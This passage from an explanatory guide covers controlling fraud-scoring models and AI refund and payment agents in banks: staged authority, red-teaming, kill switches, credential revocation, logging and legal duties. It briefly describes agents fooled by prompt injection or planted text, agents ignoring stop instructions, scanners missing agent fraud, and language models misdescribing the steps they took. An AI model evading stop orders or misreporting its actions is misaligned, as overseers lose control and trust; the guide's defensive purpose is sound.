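The cost adds up to nearly $1.2 million a year. Stripe reduced the cost of its own sample by releasing more payments with scores near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. To correct for this, Stripe counts a released payment that had a 1 in 50 chance of release as 50 payments. One that had a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000, so a single such payment can distort the whole estimate. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compares statistical methods for limiting this problem.

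Random release also gives thieves a small chance of success, which they can raise by retrying. If each attempt has a separate 1% chance of release, a thief who tries the same payment 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The bank should make one random draw for each pair of customer and payee, so that retrying gives the same result, and release at most one payment per customer. It should also refund any victim in full, since it released the payment for its own purposes, and never randomly release a payment held for sanctions reasons.

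Where an analyst can check by phone whether a transaction is fraudulent, investigating a random sample is cheaper than releasing it. But the sample has to include some less suspicious cases. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a higher chance of selection for the more suspicious ones.

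### Shadow mode and the first live payments

*Shadow mode* means running the system on live data while its decisions have no effect. Engineers can find out whether a data feed goes blank at weekends, whether the model returns a decision in time for an instant payment, and how many customers' payments it would have blocked. The bank also sees what happens to those payments, unless an existing system stops them.

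If the example bank had no other automatic blocking, each week of shadow mode would cost it about $2.2 million in frauds that the new model could have stopped. That is a good reason to limit shadow mode to a few weeks.

Shadow mode is less informative for an agent. If the agent would have asked a customer for a photo of the torn coat, it never gets the photo, and the shop can only guess how the rest of the case would have gone. The shop can instead have the agent propose each step to a member of staff, who carries it out. Mao and colleagues describe levels of authority that work well as the next steps. At first, the agent handles a few approved types of transaction within strict limits, while people decide the exceptions. Later, it handles a broader range with periodic review. For the refund agent, that could mean refunds up to $20, then up to $200. The Financial Stability Board likewise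 suggests limiting what agents can access until the firm is confident they can use it safely.

When the scoring model goes live, the example bank could let it place holds for a random 5% of customers. The faulty update described earlier would then stop about 5,000 legitimate payments a day instead of 100,000. For the other 95%, the bank would record what the model would have done and see what happens, so it wouldn't need random releases until the model acts for everyone.

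The system will probably perform slightly better at this stage than it will once it protects every customer, because thieves have little reason to study a system that protects only one customer in twenty.

### Conditions for gaining and losing authority

The Financial Stability Board prefers that firms set performance thresholds before they see the results. In one of its case studies, a large bank built a machine learning model to replace a simpler one in its trading business. The new model didn't consistently outperform the old one, and its training data didn't represent the conditions it would face. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model.

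The example bank might use these conditions for its scoring model:

| Stage | Move up if | Step back if |
|---|---|---|
| Past payments | In each of four later months, the model catches at least 75% of fraud and wrongly flags at most 0.12% of legitimate payments | Not applicable |
| Shadow mode for four weeks | It answers within one second for 99.9% of payments and flags between 1,900 and 2,700 a day | A data feed or the model changes, in which case the bank repeats the tests on past payments |
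| Holds for 5% of customers for ten weeks | Precision is at least 11%, staff lift 95% of wrong holds within four hours, and a rehearsal stops the system within 20 minutes | It wrongly flags more than 0.15% of legitimate payments over a week |
| Holds for all customers | Releasing payments is a separate power and needs its own tests | The estimated catch rate falls below 70% over a month, or the newest reliable outcomes are more than 90 days old |

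The ten weeks allow for outcomes that take 60 days to arrive. Stepping back means returning to the previous stage while staff investigate, which is different from an emergency stop. Managers should agree on these conditions in advance, because people easily find excuses for a system they are used to.

The age limit in the last row matters because a good record becomes weaker evidence of current performance as it ages. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a procedure that accounts for this. Analysts check a random sample of payments. For each action, the procedure calculates an upper bound on the error rate from the checks whose outcomes are known, then adds an allowance for how much the rate may have worsened since. The system may take that action alone only if the total is within the firm's limit.

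In Deng's example from online shopping, analysts had checked 6,643 low-scoring payments and found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The calculated upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the firm's limit of 2%, so the system could approve such payments automatically. But the checks were 15 days old on average. If the firm had assumed the error rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the upper bound would have been about 2.7%, and analysts would have had to review the payments. Across the whole test, this assumption cut the share of payments handled automatically from 84% to 5%.

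The firm has to choose the allowance itself. Deng proves that past checks can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. On a fourth dataset, of artificial account applications, even a large allowance hardly reduced automation, so one setting won't suit every system. The principle is sound, although the tests used old data and simulated checks.

The checks also take analysts' time. With a three-day wait for outcomes, checking 5% of the shopping payments left 27% of all payments for people to review. Checking 10% reduced that to 23%, because the extra evidence justified more automation, but checking 30% raised it to 38%. The evidence never justified automatic blocking on the shopping or card data when the limit was that at most 5% of blocked payments could be legitimate. The example bank's holds would far exceed that limit, and they are tolerable only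 because staff can lift them.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 3,000 independent test requests without a wrong refund. If its failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For the refund agent, that limit is about 1 in 1,000.

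The agent's 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that its failure rate is under 1 in 1,000. To support a claim of under 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. Even then, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could make one wrong refund a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers produce 30,000 requests by rewording 50 complaints, the test covers little more than those 50 complaints. Srivastava and Paul (2026) are unusually open about the limits of their test data in *Agentic Commerce Bench*. They disclose that one pool of 758 test texts contained only 51 different ones. One of their detectors raised no false alarms on a separate set of 80 honest texts, and they report a false-alarm rate of at most 3.8% rather than zero.

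The rule fails against an attacker who adapts, because it depends on future requests resembling the test requests, and an attacker searches for exceptions. Suppose one wording in 100,000 fools the agent. A test of 30,000 random requests has a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker whose software tries 100,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding it, and can then use it every time. The adapted prompt injections described earlier worked similarly. A clean record is good evidence that accidents are rare, but the bank has to rely on the policy gate's limits for protection against attackers.

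### Frauds that security scanners miss

*Agentic Commerce Bench* tests whether software can detect fraud against agents that spend money. It covers 20 types of fraud in artificial traffic modelled on 1,068 real settlements and the prices of 1,647 services. In six types, a genuine seller cheats, for example by charging more than its quoted price.

Srivastava and Paul tried garak, a widely used security scanner, on the four types of fraud that show up in an agent's written reasoning. Its jailbreak detectors, which look for attempts to make a model ignore its rules, caught none of them. The detectors worked correctly on an ordinary jailbreak, but they gave a score of zero to an agent's sentence about splitting a payment into three to stay under a limit, because it contains no jailbreak. A bank that relies on such a scanner has therefore not tested for these types of fraud.

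A language model acting as judge did better on that sentence, but on average it caught only 26% of cases across the four types, and it wrongly flagged 13% of honest cases.

The paper's detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types. They caught 3% of overcharging. About one honest purchase in seven cost at least 15% more than its quote, so a stricter check would refuse about a fifth of legitimate traffic. Simple comparisons did far better. A check for duplicate charges caught every case in which a seller provoked repeated payments, and 410 of 411 accidental double payments.

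Each type had only about 30 test cases, so the individual rates could be off by 19 percentage points. The authors also work for the company that makes the detectors, although the poor results don't favor its product.

They weakened their detectors in steps and confirmed that the benchmark ranked the versions correctly, a check worth copying. The shop could switch off the gate's duplicate check in a test copy and run its tests again. If the results don't change, the tests never covered that check.

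### Attack the whole system

The Financial Stability Board recommends *red-teaming*, in which staff try to break the system. Staff testing a payment system should attack the whole chain, including the policy gate, the people who approve large payments, and the phone line. Even if a forged invoice doesn't fool the agent, a tired approver may accept it.

The testers start with what an outsider has, such as a customer account and the ability to send invoices. Over several weeks, they see the result of each attempt and change their approach. They try to move money to an account the bank has set up for the test, or to get a chosen test customer blocked. In a second round, the bank gives them the gate's rules and a copy of the model, because both could leak.

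The bank should record how much money the testers moved before someone stopped them, and compare it with the exposure it calculated. If it calculated an exposure of $40,000 for the refund agent and the testers moved $90,000, the calculation left out an action, a connection between systems or a delay. If they moved less than $40,000, the calculation could still be too low, because the testers may not have found the best attack. After each repair, the testers should try new attacks, because repeating the old one only confirms that the repair works.

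### Drift and new model versions

*Drift* means that the payments, or the link between their details and fraud, change after the tests. The swing in eBay's precision between April and May shows how fast this can happen. Common drift alarms use only payments with known outcomes, so they are delayed when those outcomes arrive late. The bank can monitor the model's scores immediately, but Deng warns that two periods with similar scores may carry different risks. For example, victims of a new scam might make ordinary-looking payments from their own phones, which would barely change the scores.

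Besides random releases, the bank therefore needs to check a few low-scoring payments by hand every day. If drift has made the model worse, one option the Financial Stability Board lists is restricting it to lower-risk uses until the concern passes. The example bank could still let the model hold payments but no longer let it release them.

When a supplier changes the model behind an agent, the 30,000 clean trials no longer count, because they tested only the old version. The shop should keep the old version running while it tests both on the same 10,000 past requests. If the results differ on 150, staff can read all of those in a day or two. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the shop also needs to repeat its other tests. The red team also has to look for new attacks, since a model that resists every old attack may be vulnerable to a different one.

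The new version then starts with the $20 limit. If the supplier withdraws the old version before testing is finished, the agent goes back to proposing refunds for staff to carry out.

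## Stop the system, fall back and repair the damage

Moving an agent back from paying refunds to only proposing them reduces its power without switching it off. The Financial Stability Board's June draft counts this as a form of kill switch, along with complete shutdown. Having several levels of restriction helps because staff may hesitate to stop the whole system.

The example bank could use the grades below. The times are targets that it would have to confirm in a rehearsal.

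| Grade | Who may order it | What triggers it automatically | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the caps | Any analyst on duty | Refunds use up half the daily cap before noon | Seconds, from the next request |
| Remove one action, such as refunds | Any analyst on duty | 50 refunds for the same reason in an hour | Seconds |
| Return to alerts only | Any analyst on duty, who then calls the supervisor | More than 30 flags in five minutes | Under a minute, including switching on fallback rules |
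| Full halt | The shift supervisor or the security engineer on duty | The log stops working, or a payment goes out that the policy gate never approved | Seconds for new actions, longer for payments already sent |

A full halt also stops the alerts, which analysts need during an attack, so fewer people are allowed to order it. One of those people has to be on duty whenever the system runs.

Analysts can have the other powers because a mistaken stop is fairly cheap. The scoring model prevents about $320,000 a day in theft, so switching off its holds for 20 minutes costs about $4,400, even with no fallback. The faulty update described earlier would wrongly stop 1,400 payments in the same time. Restarting is riskier, so it should require two people, one from outside the team that runs the system.

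Thieves can exploit a trigger that stops the system automatically. If 30 flags in five minutes switch off the holds, a thief could send 30 small, suspicious payments from stolen accounts, then send large ones. An automatic stop should therefore always switch on a fallback that still holds risky payments.

### Take away the credential

If staff revoke the system's credential at the policy gate, the gate rejects the system's next request whatever the model does. An instruction to stop works only if the model reads and follows it. An agent may not read a new message until it has finished its current chain of steps, and may ignore the message if it is following planted text. A scoring model can't take instructions at all.

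Staff have to revoke the credentials of every copy of the agent and of any other agent it can ask for help. They also have to close any route around the gate, such as a nightly file that another program uses to decline payments. EFR recommends that firms list possible bypasses and explicitly ban them. It also recommends that a system pause, call in a person or switch to a restricted mode if the layer that checks its most serious actions fails.

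Revoking a credential doesn't affect requests that the gate has already accepted. Refunds in the 30-minute queue are the easiest to deal with, because staff can freeze the queue, then cancel the wrong refunds and let the legitimate ones continue.

A payment that the bank has sent but the payment network has not confirmed is harder to handle. Sending it again could pay the recipient twice, and assuming that it failed could leave a fraud victim without help. The bank should count the money as gone until the network confirms what happened.

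Payments already on hold can also get stuck, because the stopped system may have been the only thing that released them. With one-hour holds, the example bank has about 97 payments waiting at any moment on a normal day. A separate timer has to keep running, and staff need a way to release those payments without the system.

### Should payments pass or stop when the monitor fails?

In August 2025, PayPal payments in Germany first went through unchecked and then stopped. PayPal collects money by direct debit, which means that it requests the money from the customer's bank. KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026) doesn't name PayPal, but its description matches the incident. The company's filters were off from Friday evening to Monday morning, and the requests that reached the banks included some for several hundred million euros each. The banks then blocked every payment from the company.

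PayPal blamed a coding error in a system update and said the error disrupted processing for less than 5% of its German customers (*IR Newsletter PYPL September 2025*, 2025). The value of the blocked payments is uncertain. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* repeats a newspaper's figure of more than €10 billion, but also cites a banking source whose range started far lower.

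These accounts come from the company, a consultancy and the press. Heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect* reports that Luxembourg's financial regulator, which supervises PayPal in Europe, said it saw no major disruption that required it to intervene. But the block could hurt many shops, since PayPal handles almost 30% of German online retail sales.

KPMG says that the banks' monitoring checked for unusual behaviour by individual customers but lacked adequate rules for a sudden jump in requests from one company or for extremely large consumer debits. Staff also mostly didn't review alerts at weekends. A limit of €50,000 per consumer debit would have stopped a request for several hundred million euros without affecting ordinary purchases.

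The example bank can prepare similar rules. Suppose its scoring model fails for three hours, during which customers make 250,000 payments. Fifty are fraudulent and worth $50,000 in total.

| Response | Fraud that gets through | Honest payments stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, for comparison | $10,000 | 250 |
| Let everything pass | $50,000 | None |
| Block everything | None | 250,000 |
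| Hold payments from an unknown phone to a payee added in the last 24 hours | $30,000 | 750 |
| Limit each customer to $2,000 a day | $30,000 to $40,000 | 2,500 |
| Delay payments to payees added in the last 24 hours by four hours | $14,000 | 10,000 |

These figures are based on invented but plausible assumptions. The simple rule catches 40% of frauds and wrongly holds 0.3% of honest payments. Five of the frauds exceed the $2,000 limit, and those five average $4,000. The limit stops all five if the thieves don't adapt, but thieves who do can still take $2,000 from each victim.

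The delay applies to 45 of the frauds and 4% of honest payments. It works well because the model is running again before the first delayed payment goes out, and the model then catches 36 of the 45 frauds. If the outage lasted more than four hours, delayed payments would start to go out unchecked.

Blocking everything is worthwhile only if it costs each honest customer less than 20 cents, which is very unlikely when it stops wages and rent. The delay is worthwhile if it costs less than $3.60 per honest payment, and the simple rule if it costs less than about $27. The bank should probably start with the simple rule and delay only larger payments to new payees. The rule creates 770 cases, which ten analysts would need nearly eight hours to review, so these holds have to last longer than the usual hour.

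The rule and the delay both let customers pay a landlord they have paid before. The amount limit could stop a small firm from paying its staff, so businesses need a limit based on their usual payroll. With instant euro payments, the bank usually has to refuse a payment instead of delaying it.

The fraud losses could also be much higher than the $50,000 in the table, which is an estimate for an outage that no thief notices. KPMG describes how criminals might discover such an outage and then use fake and stolen accounts to submit large numbers of debits.

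Card payments can use amount limits too. Participants at a Deutsche Bundesbank forum in November 2025 discussed letting card terminals approve payments offline up to a limit, or collect the money later, as some airlines do on board. They hadn't settled who would bear the losses.

### A backup can fail with the main system

On 1 June 2018, Visa's European card system failed for ten hours, although either of its two data centres could process all its European transactions alone. Part of a network switch in the primary centre failed without shutting the switch down completely, which kept the backup switch from taking over and delayed the move to the secondary centre (Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals rare datacentre switch fault as root cause*).

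About 5.2 million card payments failed. According to Tech Monitor, Visa admitted to Parliament that it had no software to detect such a failure automatically. The Bank of England (2019) later announced supervisory action. By then, Visa had commissioned an independent review, agreed its scope with the Bank and the payments regulator, and accepted all the recommendations.

A scoring model can also fail partially, for example by promptly answering every request with a score of 0.02. A check that tests only whether the model responds would miss this. The example bank can instead send the model an obviously fraudulent test payment every minute and switch to the fallback rule if two in a row score low. The rule should run on separate equipment with its own copy of the payee records, or the same fault could disable both the model and the rule.

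### When a model provider goes down

An outage at an outside model provider can stop an agent halfway through a case, perhaps after it has cancelled an order but before it has requested the refund. Staff need to know which steps the agent completed, and the gate's duplicate check must keep working when they take over.

The Financial Stability Board suggests arranging a second provider or a way to run the service manually. Suppose the shop receives 280 refund requests a day and a person needs six minutes for each. That is 28 hours of work a day, so the shop could move four people from other jobs to do it. To work manually, the bank that used a language model to close half its alerts would need 34 analysts instead of 28.

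EFR recommends using models from several providers, mainly because an update can make a model worse. This also helps during an outage, but the shop has to test the second model beforehand and give it the same low limits as any new version. Two providers may rent computers from the same cloud company and fail together. If many banks depend on one provider, they will all look for a replacement at the same time, so a contract for spare capacity is more useful than a list of alternatives. The Board also suggests joint exercises with providers.

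### Record enough to reconstruct one decision

To explain or repair a decision, an investigator has to know what the system received and did at the time. For the $4,800 transfer, the record might look like this:

| What the log holds | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the system received them | $4,800, payee added six minutes earlier, unknown phone |
| Versions of the model, rules and any prompt | Model 14, rule set 31, threshold 0.90 |
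| Score | 0.93 |
| Tools called, with the values sent and returned | Looked up the phone's history and found none |
| Gate result | Allowed the hold, but refused the agent's request to release it |
| Approver and the information shown | Analyst 27, who saw the payment details and phoned the customer |
| Time of each step | Hold at 11.40 p.m., case opened at 11.52, payment released at 12.10 a.m. |

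The log has to store the inputs themselves because a later lookup would return different values. For example, a payee and phone that were new at the time of the transaction would no longer count as new a week later. The log also has to store an agent's outputs, since running the agent again may produce different ones. If the agent keeps notes between cases, the log should include every change to them.

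An agent's explanation is weaker evidence of what it did than its tool calls. In a Financial Stability Board example, an insurer takes account of research suggesting that a language model may describe different steps from the ones it followed.

The bank should log the payments it lets through as well as those it flags, because victims may report a missed fraud weeks later. At 2 kilobytes each, a day's 2 million payments take up only 4 gigabytes.

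The gate and the payment software should write the log to a separate system that lets them add entries but not change old ones. Each entry can include a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so changing an entry without recalculating its code and all later ones leaves a mismatch. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the codes or delete the latest entries. The bank can detect this by sending the newest code and the number of entries to another organisation every few minutes, then checking the log against those records.

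The log also contains a lot of personal data. The bank can replace names and account numbers with stand-ins, and keep customers' messages and invoices in a separate encrypted store. When it no longer needs a document, it deletes that document's decryption key, making the document unreadable. The log's codes will still match the encrypted document if the bank calculated them from that version. The bank should require investigators to give a case number before opening these documents, and should record who opened them.

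### Find and repair every wrong action

The bank starts by finding the first wrong action, which may have happened well before the first alarm. It then runs the last good version of the model on every payment from that point on and compares the results with what happened. Waiting for complaints would miss customers who gave up or never noticed, which was a failing in Bank of America's case.

Suppose the faulty update has wrongly stopped 1,400 payments in 20 minutes. About four of the held payments are real frauds, so releasing everything would be a mistake. The old model flags those four and about 28 honest payments. Ten analysts can review these 32 in about 20 minutes, while the bank releases the rest.

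Some customers will already have paid another way, so releasing a held payment late could pay the same bill twice. heise online reports that after the PayPal incident, a processor for German savings banks checked individual payments by hand to avoid double bookings. The example bank could check with customers before releasing any payment it has held for more than an hour, starting with those whose rent or wages are due that day.

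If the fault let fraud through, the bank should first try to recall the payments, because the receiving accounts may be empty within minutes. It should ask the receiving banks to freeze the money while its analysts confirm the details, and refund victims from its own funds if the recall fails. It should also decide before any incident who pays late fees and other charges. Days after the incident, PayPal couldn't tell heise online what would happen to bank fees for rejected payments, or whether merchants would receive outstanding money automatically.

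A program that corrects hundreds of payments also acts automatically on transactions, and an error in it could harm the same customers again. Staff can run it on 20 payments first, check the results and then approve the rest.

The bank also has to stop retraining the model until it has corrected the labels. If the 1,400 honest payments entered the training data as fraud, they would outnumber the real frauds that the model catches in four days. The bank also needs to relabel missed frauds as fraud. Staff should remove any false notes from the agent's memory, and tell other firms if the bank wrongly reported a customer to a shared fraud list.

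The bank should tell each affected customer what happened and what it has corrected. By the legal deadline, supervisors need the start and stop times, the number of customers affected, the amounts involved and a list of outstanding repairs. The Financial Stability Board also encourages firms to share information about incidents and near misses with one another, which could warn other banks that use the same provider.

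### A Friday-night exercise

The example bank can test all of this at 9 p.m. on a Friday, without warning the staff on duty. Engineers use a test copy of the payment system, invented customers and the real on-call phone numbers.

| What the engineers do | What the bank has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Make the model give every payment a score of 0.02 | The fallback rule takes over within three minutes |
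| Make the refund agent ignore every instruction to stop | The gate accepts no refund more than 10 seconds after staff revoke its credential |
| Interrupt the network while 20 payments are in progress | Staff establish the status of all 20 within 30 minutes, and none goes out twice |
| Disconnect the model provider for four hours | Staff handle every urgent case within an hour, and the backup model stays within its limits |
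| Alter one log entry and delete another | The bank detects both changes and reconstructs a chosen decision within 30 minutes |
| Wrongly block 200 test customers, half of whom never complain | Staff find all 200, correct their payments within four hours and keep the false labels out of training |
| Ask one person to restart the system | The system stays off until a second person approves |

The Financial Stability Board describes a library of test scenarios for British financial firms. In one, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts, then makes unauthorised payments. The example bank could run a harder test based on this scenario by giving its testers two false staff accounts and seeing whether they can approve a restart. If they can, requiring two people to approve a restart offers no protection until the bank checks that both accounts belong to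 real employees.

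## Check the design against legal duties

The laws that apply to an acting system govern what happens to customers' money and data, and few of them mention AI. They hold the bank responsible whether a clerk, a software rule or an AI agent made the decision, so the bank has to check each action in its inventory against several duties. These duties differ by country, and some of the rules below changed during 2026.

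### Monitoring transactions

Nacha's new fraud-monitoring rules took effect in March and June 2026. They require banks that send ACH transfers, and businesses that originate them, to have risk-based processes for spotting payments that are unauthorised or obtained under "false pretenses". Banks that receive the money must also monitor incoming credits. Everyone covered must review their processes at least once a year.

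Nacha's definition of false pretenses covers a caller who pretends to be from the victim's bank, but generally not a seller who takes money for goods that don't exist. Nacha's rules don't require a bank to check every payment, or to check any payment before processing it. A bank can comply by using a dashboard, so it can choose whether to hold payments automatically.

European technical standards on customer authentication also require payment firms to look for unauthorised or fraudulent payments. Firms must consider at least the amount, known fraud schemes, stolen login details, signs of malware and unusual use of the customer's device. The example bank's input table covers most of these.

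Anti-money-laundering laws add a duty to report suspicious customers to the authorities. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), an English court defined suspicion as thinking there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. A model's output of 0.93 is not suspicion in this sense, so a member of staff should probably review the case before the bank reports it.

### Managing model risk

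In April 2026, the three federal bank regulators in the United States replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The example bank's scoring model fits this definition, but its rule for payments above $3,000 to new payees doesn't, because the guidance excludes rule-based software that isn't based on such theories.

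The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving. A footnote adds that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide its controls for any system the guidance leaves out, so a bank that runs a payment agent still needs controls for it.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it contains no enforceable standards. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

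The guidance is useful even without legal force. It advises banks to validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model before then, it should limit the model's use or monitor it closely. The guidance also calls for more analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. This would apply if the example bank let its alert-ranking model trigger refunds, even if the model hadn't changed.

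Along with the guidance, the regulators promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". It had probably not appeared by mid-November. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the year's main developments in this area and doesn't mention one, but this is weak evidence because a law firm's summary could have left it out.

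Meanwhile, the OCC filled part of the gap by itself with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that introduces a framework for examiners who assess banks' AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary systems.) The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, and that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

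Examiners may sort AI systems into four tiers using seven factors, according to Steptoe. The factors are the consequences of the decision, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, where the system came from, and whether the action can be reversed. The Financial Stability Board's draft left reversibility out of its list of risks. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says examiners may look more closely at payment agents and at systems that release fraud holds. It also lists least privilege, rate limits, kill switches and tested fallbacks among the framework's controls.

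The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But an examiner who has read it will probably ask the questions in it. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may write down an agent's limits in testable terms, and an examiner may treat an action outside those limits as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. By that standard, it is a control failure if an agent permitted only to propose refunds pays one, even to a customer who was owed the money.

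Reuters reported in October that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were also asking banks how they limit and shut down their AI agents and audit the agents' decisions (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have new questions and risk tiers for their examiners to use, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

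The two federal documents contain little about old rules engines that freeze accounts. These engines don't count as models under the April guidance, and the November framework is mostly about newer technology. The same would have been true of Bank of America's fraud filter, but regulators still fined the bank for harming its customers.

The European Union's AI Act does not class fraud detection as "high-risk", although some suppliers and trade articles say it does. That label would bring heavy duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Point 5(b) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The exception depends on the system's purpose, so if the example bank also used its fraud scores to decide who gets an overdraft, the exception would not cover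 that use. An agent that chats with customers must also make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed broader guidelines on AI risk management that cover all financial institutions and include generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The consultation ran until the end of January 2026, and the regulator proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it issues the final text. Rating reliance is useful for payments because it distinguishes a model that advises an analyst from one that acts alone.

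### Protecting data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it secure. It also gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership, all of which payment records can reveal. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can qualify for this extra protection even if it reveals such facts only indirectly, so a list of payees that includes a clinic and a church may well qualify.

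Special category data matters more when a system acts automatically, because Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions with significant effects if they are based on such data, unless the customer explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Data minimisation also helps, provided the bank leaves out the payee's type of organisation as well as the name.

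American banks have legal duties to protect customer information. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that AI tools may retain or reproduce what customers tell them, or infer facts that customers never disclosed. If an agent writes its inferences into case notes, the bank has to protect those too.

### Explaining a decision and hearing an appeal

Article 22 also gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, challenge the decision and have a human review it.

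The GDPR doesn't specify which payment decisions are significant. They range from a ten-minute hold on a restaurant bill, which almost certainly isn't significant, to a freeze on the account that receives someone's wages, which almost certainly is. Cases like the $4,800 deposit fall in between, since the customer could lose the flat because of a four-day hold. The bank is safest if it offers a human review of every decline and freeze, and of any hold that lasts past the payment's due date.

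Article 22 can still apply when a person makes the final decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from the agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

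The case was about credit, and courts may treat fraud differently. But the same reasoning could apply to a supplier's fraud score if the bank almost always declines payments that score badly, or to an analyst who approves everything the model recommends. The planted cases used to detect rubber-stamping would then be useful as legal evidence that the bank's analysts make the decisions.

In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

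That kind of explanation can help thieves evade a fraud model. If the bank says it would have released the payment had the payee been added more than 24 hours earlier, an honest customer learns why it was held, but a thief also learns to wait a day. The Court allows a firm to submit a trade secrecy claim to a regulator or a judge, who weighs it against the customer's right. A bank can usually avoid the dispute by leaving out the thresholds and naming only the facts that raised its suspicion ("a new payee and a phone we haven't seen before"), which thieves can guess anyway.

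Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in early 2026. Firms may now make more kinds of decisions automatically, but they must still tell people about significant ones, provide human intervention and let people challenge the result. The same appeals desk could therefore serve British and European customers.

American law gives no general right to an explanation when a payment is held. Lenders must give reasons in an adverse action notice when they refuse credit, but a card payment refused at a till usually doesn't count as a refusal of credit. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's tiers take explainability into account, including whether a firm can trace an output to reasons good enough for such a notice.

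### Refunding losses

Whether the bank has to refund the $4,800 transfer depends mainly on who sent it. The table applies if the transfer is an ordinary domestic payment from a consumer's account.

| Where | A thief sent it | The customer sent it after a fraudster tricked them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The bank pays all but $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or login within two business days of finding out, or all but $500 if later | Usually the customer bears the loss |
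| European Union | The bank pays all but €50 at most, unless the customer was grossly negligent or dishonest | Usually the customer bears the loss |
| United Kingdom | The bank pays all but £35 at most, with similar exceptions | The two banks pay half each, up to £85,000, and may deduct up to £100 |

(An American customer can lose more by waiting over 60 days to report a theft that appears on a statement.)

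Since October 2024, the British rule for tricked customers has normally required the bank to pay within five business days, though the bank can pause that deadline to gather information. It can refuse to pay a grossly negligent customer unless the customer was vulnerable to the fraud. In November 2025, the EU's institutions provisionally agreed on a regulation that would make banks refund customers who were fooled by someone posing as their bank. The regulation has a transition period, so the older payment services directive still governed these cases in late 2026.

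A model may be unable to tell a thief's payment from one that a customer was tricked into making. A system that refunds automatically has to distinguish the two, usually based on what the customer says. In the US, this distinction determines who bears the whole loss. A tricked customer can learn to say "it wasn't me", which is another reason to rely on data saved at the time of the payment.

Legal deadlines also affect the design. EU and British banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless they have reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and tell the authorities. An American bank has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally credits the account, and longer in a few cases.

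American law requires a bank to investigate a claim before rejecting it and to explain its findings in writing, but allows the bank to pay a claim immediately. An automated system can therefore approve small refunds on its own and send claims it would reject to a person. Bank of America instead rejected claims automatically based on three indicators.

### Reporting incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets deadlines for reporting major technology incidents. A bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one about a month later.

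An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets two of several thresholds. The thresholds include lasting more than 24 hours, costing more than €100,000, and affecting more than 10% of the service's customers or 100,000 of them. A break-in that could expose data can be enough by itself.

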